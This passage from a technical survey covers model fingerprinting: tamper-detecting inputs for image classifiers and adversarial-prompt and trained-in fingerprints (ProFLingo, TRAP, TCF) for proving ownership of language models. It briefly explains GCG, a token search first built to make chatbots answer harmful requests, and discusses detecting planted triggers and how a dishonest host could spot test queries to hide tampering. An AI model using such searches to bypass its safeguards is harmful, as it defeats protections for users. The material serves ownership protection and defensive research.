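Large logits help reveal tampering because they often come from strong signals inside the network, which multiply any change in the weights. Suppose one class's logit exceeds another's by 0.05, and tampering raises the second class's logit by 1%. With logits around 2, the second class gains 0.02 and the model's answer stays the same, but with logits around 20, it gains 0.20 and overtakes the first. SDBF also spreads its inputs over different parts of the boundary, so that a local change is more likely to affect at least one of them.

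Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) compared five such methods on nine combinations of network and image collection in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. They altered each model in 30 ways, including light retraining, hidden triggers, flipped bits and compression, and counted how often the top class changed. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, it changed for the fingerprints than for ordinary images. MiSentry, which is not in this report's earlier comparisons, computes its inputs using a collection of altered models.

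| Method | Extra changes of answer |
|---|---|
| SDBF | 42.3 |
| IBSF | 38.7 |
| PublicCheck | 22.3 |
| MiSentry | 13.7 |
| Sensitive samples | 5.9 |

SDBF only slightly outperforms IBSF, so most of its advantage over the older methods seems to come from using points where several classes meet, as IBSF already does.

The figure for sensitive samples is surprisingly low, given that a single sample detected about 94% of the models with a hidden trigger in the original tests. But Hoque and colleagues used different networks and attacks, and their version maximizes the gradient of one combined score rather than summing the gradients of all the outputs. The method also doesn't look for a boundary, and the comparison counts only changes of the top class.

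### Allowing routine changes

A test that fails at any change is inconvenient if the host has permission to make some changes. A hospital might let its host compress a diagnostic model to run faster, but still want to know if somebody plants a trigger in it. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed inputs for which the model should give the same answers after fine-tuning, pruning or quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, but different answers after malicious tampering. The method doesn't alter the model, so its inputs are a fingerprint in the sense used here, even though the title calls it watermarking.

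Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, give the loss that the search minimizes:

$$\text{Loss}=L\big(F(X),T\big)+\alpha\,\|S(X)-S(M)\|_2$$

$X$ is the altered image, $T$ its true class and $M$ a natural image of that class. $F$ is the model's output and $S$ its list of logits. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, makes the logits of $X$ resemble those of $M$, whose classification should survive a mild change to the model.

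Gao and colleagues describe the two terms as balancing closeness to the boundary against similarity to natural images. In the printed formula, though, both terms pull $X$ toward class $T$, so how close the image stays to the boundary must depend on where the search starts and when it stops.

Yuan and colleagues report up to 100% accuracy in detecting malicious tampering and more than 75% in tolerating accidental changes. If the second figure is the share of routine changes that pass, up to one in four could raise a false alarm. An owner who updates a model every week could then face up to about one false alarm a month.

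The weights also don't show why somebody changed them. Attackers use fine-tuning to plant triggers, and a host that secretly compresses a model may use the same method as one that has permission. He and colleagues count compression as an attack, while Yuan and colleagues count it as routine. The contract has to specify which changes are allowed. If it names the permitted versions, the owner can also make a strict fingerprint for each instead of a semi-fragile one.

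### What a model update does to user fingerprints

ActiveGuard's credentials are meant to identify customers, but they also have some of the properties of a tamper test. With ten classes, a top confidence of 0.20 leaves an average of about 0.09 for each other class. This can put the input near several decision boundaries at once, which is where IBSF and SDBF look for sensitivity. The comparison is an inference from the published design, and no experiment tested it.

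The narrow tolerance probably matters more than the nearby decision boundaries. At a confidence of 0.20, with the nine other classes equally likely, the top class's logit leads the others by about 0.81, and an update must close that gap to change the class. But a shift of only about 0.06 moves the confidence to 0.21 and locks the customer out. Raising the confidence to 0.40 makes the class harder to change, because the lead grows to 1.79, but it doesn't protect the login, since a shift of about 0.04 is still enough to break the credential.

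Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 7,000 images and then checked the owner's watermark but not the user fingerprints, so nobody knows how many customers would need new fingerprints. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, rising from 91.46% to 91.53%, but this doesn't show that the fingerprints survived, because a model can classify the same photographs correctly while its probabilities for unusual images shift by more than 0.01.

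An owner can check whether an update breaks any issued fingerprints by running them all through the new version before release, and can then replace those that fail. With 200 customers, this takes only 200 queries. Alternatively, the owner could keep the old version just for logins, so that updates to the main model don't affect the credentials.

*DeepAuth* deliberately builds in this fragility. Lao and colleagues give each user a slightly different copy of the model, whose answers to a set of key images form a signature. They retrain each copy to switch its answers to chosen key images but keep its answers to the images just before and after each one in the search. This moves the boundary only slightly, so the key images stay close to it. On CIFAR-10, this worked for 99.9% of 1,024 signatures, and the copies gave the same answers as the original on about 98% of ordinary images.

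A fragile signature, if intact, shows whose copy of the model it is and that nobody has altered it. But a thief who alters the copy destroys the evidence of where it came from, so fragile signatures are better for checking an honest customer's model than for tracing a leak.

### Sensitive queries are easier to recognize

All these tests assume that the host treats test queries like any others. Hoque and colleagues proved that sensitivity itself weakens this assumption. Let $\Delta$ be the average probability that tampering changes the answer to a test query, minus the same probability for an ordinary query. The best possible method of telling the two kinds apart then has a balanced accuracy of at least

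$$\frac{1+|\Delta|}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test queries and the share of ordinary queries recognized correctly. Guessing gives 50%. For IBSF, $\Delta$ is 0.387, so the minimum balanced accuracy is about 69%. The minimum is 71% for SDBF and 53% for sensitive samples. These are estimates for the alterations that Hoque and colleagues tried, and the actual accuracy can be higher.

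A dishonest host can exploit this to hide its changes, and the owner may then need more queries with sensitive fingerprints than with ordinary images.

The formula is less informative about ownership fingerprints, whose answers should seldom change. If an alteration changes 2% of the answers to the fingerprint inputs and 5% of the answers to ordinary images, $|\Delta|$ is 0.03 and the minimum is 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The fingerprint inputs may still be recognizable for other reasons, for instance if they started from random noise and look nothing like photographs.

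## Adversarial prompts as fingerprints for language models

Fingerprinting methods for images don't carry over directly to language models, because a language model's fingerprint has to be a piece of text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes by predicting one token after another. An owner can make a pixel slightly darker, but can only change a token by replacing it with another one. Answers are also harder to compare. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it predicts, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

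The owner also controls only part of the suspect model's input. The service inserts the owner's message into a template, often after a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company running the service. The service may block strange-looking messages or have another model reword them.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) found that Mixtral-8x7B answered that it was BlenderBot, a different company's chatbot. A system prompt was enough to make GPT-4 Turbo answer that it was Claude.

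Owners can instead search for a prompt that makes their own model answer in an unusual way. Most methods use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) or a close variant. Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 to make chatbots answer harmful requests. The owner chooses the desired answer and adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the prompt. For each position in the string, the gradient roughly estimates which replacement tokens would make that answer more likely. The program tries a sample of these replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this hundreds of times.

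### ProFLingo: wrong answers to easy questions

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, wrote 50 easy questions and chose a wrong answer to each. For "Where does the sun rise?", the wrong answer is that it rises in the north. The owner searches for a prefix of 32 tokens that makes the protected model give this answer. The full prompt consists of the prefix, the words "simply answer:" and the question. The search minimizes

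$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{h\in H}\log P\big(t\mid h[a]\big)$$

Here $a$ is the full prompt, $t$ is the wrong answer, and $h[a]$ is the prompt inserted into template $h$. Jin and colleagues use two templates at once because they don't know which one a suspect service uses. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.5 with one template and 0.2 with the other, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30.

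A prefix that repeated that the sun rises in the north might mislead any model, so the search uses only tokens that are parts of words and rejects any prefix that contains the keyword "north". One published prefix still contains "norte", Spanish for north, so these restrictions don't remove every hint.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it all 50 prompts, and a person counts the answers that begin with the chosen error. The table shows the match rates for two models that were popular at the time. For each, Jin and colleagues tested eight derived models, eight unrelated models, and one related model from the same developer.

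| Protected model | Derived models | Unrelated models | Related model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 12–58% | 0–4% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 14–32% | 0–2% | 70% |

The derived models often gave the correct answer instead of the chosen wrong one, but the unrelated models hardly ever gave the chosen wrong answer. The gap between the two groups is small at its narrowest, with one derived model giving the chosen wrong answer on 6 of the 50 prompts and one unrelated model on 2. Jin and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10% but acknowledge that it has no theoretical basis. Only eight unrelated models were tested, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 31%.

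The related Mistral model is a more serious problem because it matched more often than any derived model, although Jin and colleagues say it isn't a fine-tuned version of the protected model. They argue that only the original developer could train such a similar model. Even so, a high match rate doesn't always mean one model came from the other's weights.

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b themselves. The match rate fell from 100% to 72% after only 40 training examples, but then declined more slowly, and the lowest rate in a run of 240,000 examples was 24%. Meta's CodeLlama, which had more than 500 billion tokens of further training, had a match rate of only 12%. A model distilled from Llama-2-7b had a match rate of 24%, which is encouraging but is only one case.

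### TRAP: choosing a "random" number

In TRAP, the prompt asks for a random string of digits. The owner picks the digits, such as 314, in advance and searches for a suffix that makes the protected model return them. If another model chose at random, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a four-digit number.

However, language models are poor at choosing at random. Three of the models Gubri and colleagues tested always answered "1234" even without a suffix, so an owner shouldn't pick that number.

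The suffix can also contain hints of the target number. One suffix for 4713 contained "forty", "sevenones" and "XIII", which was enough for an unrelated model to answer 4713 consistently. Gubri and colleagues therefore exclude digits and 445 number-related words and expressions from the search. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this reduced the false positive rate from 3.82% to 0.13%.

The table shows how often each protected model returned the chosen number, using 100 suffixes and ten answers to each.

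| Protected model | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.3% | 95.2% | 76.8% |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0% | 97.0% | 75.5% |

Other models returned the chosen number less than 1% of the time when it had three digits and at most 0.2% of the time when it had four. The reported rate for five digits, 0.001%, is the chance of guessing the number.

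The suffixes kept working under most changes in how randomly the model picks its tokens. At the usual settings, Llama-2-7B-chat returned the number at least 81% of the time. Some system prompts made the suffixes considerably less effective.

TRAP tests whether a service runs one exact model, not whether its model derives from another. A suffix that worked on a 7-billion-parameter model never worked on the 13-billion-parameter version trained on the same data. This specificity prevents false accusations, but it may let a thief avoid detection by fine-tuning the copy.

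### How TRAP performed in an outside test

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested TRAP and seven other methods on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 language models from seven families. TRAP's overall AUC was 0.712, which is poor, though it was the highest of the four methods that only query the suspect model. At a threshold that flagged 1% of independent models, TRAP detected only 23% of the derived ones.

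The next table shows TRAP's AUC for different alterations, alongside that of a method by Yoon and colleagues that compares the weights directly. Their method measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another.

| Alteration | TRAP | Comparing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.619 | 0.981 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights | 0.661 | 1.000 |
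| Storing weights with fewer digits | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| Merging with another model | 0.670 | 1.000 |
| Distillation | 0.567 | 1.000 |

With changed system prompts, TRAP's AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76.

The perfect score is probably for an easier form of distillation, in which the distilled model starts from the original's weights. A distilled model normally has new weights, but Shao and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of the original's weights. TRAP did little better than guessing even on this easier form.

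TRAP worked much better when the protected model was a chat model. Its AUC was 0.78 to 0.89 for models trained to follow instructions, but only 0.50 to 0.71 for the versions without that training. Shao and colleagues think chat models give more consistent answers. LeaFBench did not include ProFLingo.

### TCF: asking for a letter instead of a sentence

Later methods search for prompts that still work on altered copies. Shao and colleagues describe RAP-SM, which optimizes each prompt on several known copies at once, much as Lukas and colleagues did with images. RoFL starts with the protected model's response to an unlikely string of tokens and adjusts the prompt until variants of the model give the same response.

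Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, avoid the problem of comparing sentences by using multiple-choice questions. Their method, TCF, works as follows:

1. Ask the protected model a question with four possible answers, A to D.
2. Choose a letter that the model is very unlikely to give.
3. Use GCG to find a prefix that makes the model give that letter.
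4. Send the prefix and question to the suspect model and check whether it gives the same letter.

The owner repeats this with 20 questions and counts the matches. An answer that isn't clearly one of the four letters counts as a mismatch.

Wu and colleagues measure the strength of each prompt by its log-odds. If the model gives the chosen letter with probability $q$, the log-odds are $L=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is zero at 50% and positive above that. The prompt's margin is

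$$\Gamma=\min\big(L_{\text{with prefix}},\,-L_{\text{without prefix}}\big)$$

If the prefix raises the letter's probability from 2% to 98%, both terms are about 3.89, and so is the margin.

The margin has to be large enough to allow for differences between models. In 90% of the cases Wu and colleagues measured, a derived model's log-odds with the prefix were at most 2.97 below the protected model's. An independent model's log-odds with the prefix were at most 3.98 above the protected model's without it. With a margin of 3.89, a derived model within these limits gives the chosen letter at least 72% of the time, and an independent one at most 52%.

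Under these limits, a margin above about 3.48 guarantees a gap. But the most strongly optimized prompts also started to work on independent models, as Carlini and Wagner's images did when κ rose. The program therefore stops optimizing a prompt once it reaches the required margin.

Wu and colleagues compared TCF with ProFLingo, TRAP and ZeroPrint, a method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). ZeroPrint makes small changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning and measures how the model's answers shift, rather than forcing a particular answer. The table shows the AUCs.

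| Protected model | TCF | TRAP | ProFLingo | ZeroPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.972 |
| Llama3-8B Base | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.789 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.825 | 0.891 |

TCF is the strongest adversarial-prompt method in this comparison, but each test used only 8 to 11 independent models. The average match rates for derived and independent models are also closer together than the AUCs suggest. For Llama 3, derived models matched on 45% of the prompts and independent models on 29%. The protected Llama 3 model gave the recorded letter only 65% of the time.

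### What TCF survives

TCF's AUC stayed above 0.91 when Wu and colleagues changed how randomly the models picked tokens. It stayed at 1.0 when they merged the protected Qwen3 model with another by averaging their weights in different proportions, but this was a fairly easy test because the other model was the instruction-tuned version of the protected one. Rewording the prompts weakened every method, though TCF still did best. The main robustness tests did not vary the system prompt.

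To test distillation, Wu and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model on 2,472 answers from the protected Mistral model. This raised its AUC from 0.31 to 0.88. With a single suspect model, the AUC is the share of independent models that the suspect outscores, so 0.88 corresponds to seven out of eight. TRAP and ProFLingo did not detect the copy. The result is promising, but it comes from one copy, which was trained on the same type of multiple-choice questions that the fingerprint uses.

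They also queried a protected Llama 3 chat model through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models. The model gave the recorded letter on 29% of the prompts, while three independent models did so on 0% to 12%. With TRAP, the rates were 45% for the protected model and 0% for the independent ones. Even an unaltered model may therefore match on fewer than half the prompts when somebody else runs it, so a threshold set from tests on the owner's computer could be too high.

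A service could also block the prompts because the prefixes look like gibberish. Wu and colleagues made the prompts harder to spot by scattering each prefix's tokens over four or eight places in the question.

Scattering the tokens also helps when some of the prompts leak. In one test, an attacker obtained half of the prompts and trained the copied model to answer them correctly. The match rate on the leaked prompts eventually fell to zero, but with the tokens in eight places, the rate on the secret prompts stayed at or above 80%.

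### Fingerprints trained into the model

Many papers also use "fingerprint" for a response that the owner trains into a language model. This report calls this a watermark, because the owner changes the model.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of performance. Each fingerprint pairs an ordinary-looking question with a sensible but unusual answer. For example, the marked model outputs "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany.

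To find such an answer, the program ranks the possible next tokens by probability. It skips the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 80%, then picks at random from the next three. An unlikely answer from anywhere in the vocabulary would require larger changes to the model and damage it more. During training, the program also pulls the weights back toward their original values and mixes in ordinary text.

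Because the owner picks each answer at random, there is a limit on how often an independent model can match by luck. If the owner chooses among $k$ tokens for each of $M$ questions and claims a model that matches more than $m$ times, the false positive rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

With 30 questions, three possible tokens and a threshold of 20 matches, the limit on the false positive rate is about 0.13%. It applies to any independent model, even one with the same design and training data, as long as the owner's random choices stay secret. Adversarial prompts have no such limit, because the search may find a prompt that also works on other models, so their false positive rate has to be measured in tests.

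The large number of responses is useful because a dishonest host who recognizes a test question can block it next time, so the owner needs unused questions for later tests. There are also enough responses to mark each host's copy differently.

A much smaller fingerprint can be enough if nobody finds it. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to give a single fixed response to a string of tokens they had rarely seen. This took between 6 and 26 minutes, and the response survived further training of a Llama-2 chat model on four datasets. But about 6% of random token strings also triggered the response in that model, and a filter could easily detect such a strange prompt.

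Responses trained into a model as fingerprints don't always work after deployment. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares two earlier schemes with a new one on three models. With an English system prompt, one of the earlier schemes stopped working entirely on two of the models. After fine-tuning on French conversations, the same scheme failed on all three, and the other earlier scheme worked at most 40% of the time. The new scheme worked every time in these tests.

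### What each approach costs the owner

Adversarial prompts take more computing time. ProFLingo needed about an hour and a half per prompt on one graphics processor, or 75 hours for all 50. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, ProFLingo took 26 minutes per prompt, compared with 20 for TCF and 131 for TRAP. A full set of 20 TCF prompts would take almost seven hours, many times longer than UTF's training.

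Like other watermarks, trained-in responses may slightly reduce a model's performance, and they can't help with a model that has already leaked without them. Jin and colleagues add that the owner can keep computing new adversarial prompts after revealing the old ones, whereas the number of trained-in responses is fixed at release.

An owner can use both, since an alteration that removes a trained-in response may leave some adversarial prompts working.

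### Checking that a hosted model is unchanged

ESF is another tamper test, besides RESF by Hu, Bai and colleagues. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) says that ESF looks for prompts whose output is especially sensitive at chosen token positions, and that these prompts can reveal unauthorized compression or a hidden trigger.

Because of random sampling, a single different answer doesn't prove that somebody changed the model. A customer may need to repeat each prompt and compare how often each answer appears, unless the service lets them turn off sampling.

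### Disputes over copied models

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded an unidentified language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral then confirmed that the model was Mistral's and that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it.

Shao and colleagues write that fingerprinting showed that a student group at Stanford had copied the model MiniCPM. The fingerprint seems to have been trained into the model rather than being an adversarial prompt, since Cai and colleagues cite the MiniCPM-V paper as an example of an embedded fingerprint.

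In 2025, Shao and colleagues described a later dispute over a well-known open model. Several studies suggested that its developers had built it from Qwen-2.5, based on evidence from the models' weights, without adversarial prompts. Yoon and colleagues used their method of comparing attention weights, and Zhang looked for a mathematical transformation that would turn one model's weights into the other's.

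Comparing weights worked so well on LeaFBench that anyone who can download both models has little reason to use adversarial prompts. The prompts are more useful when a company keeps a suspect model's weights private and offers the model only through a chat service.
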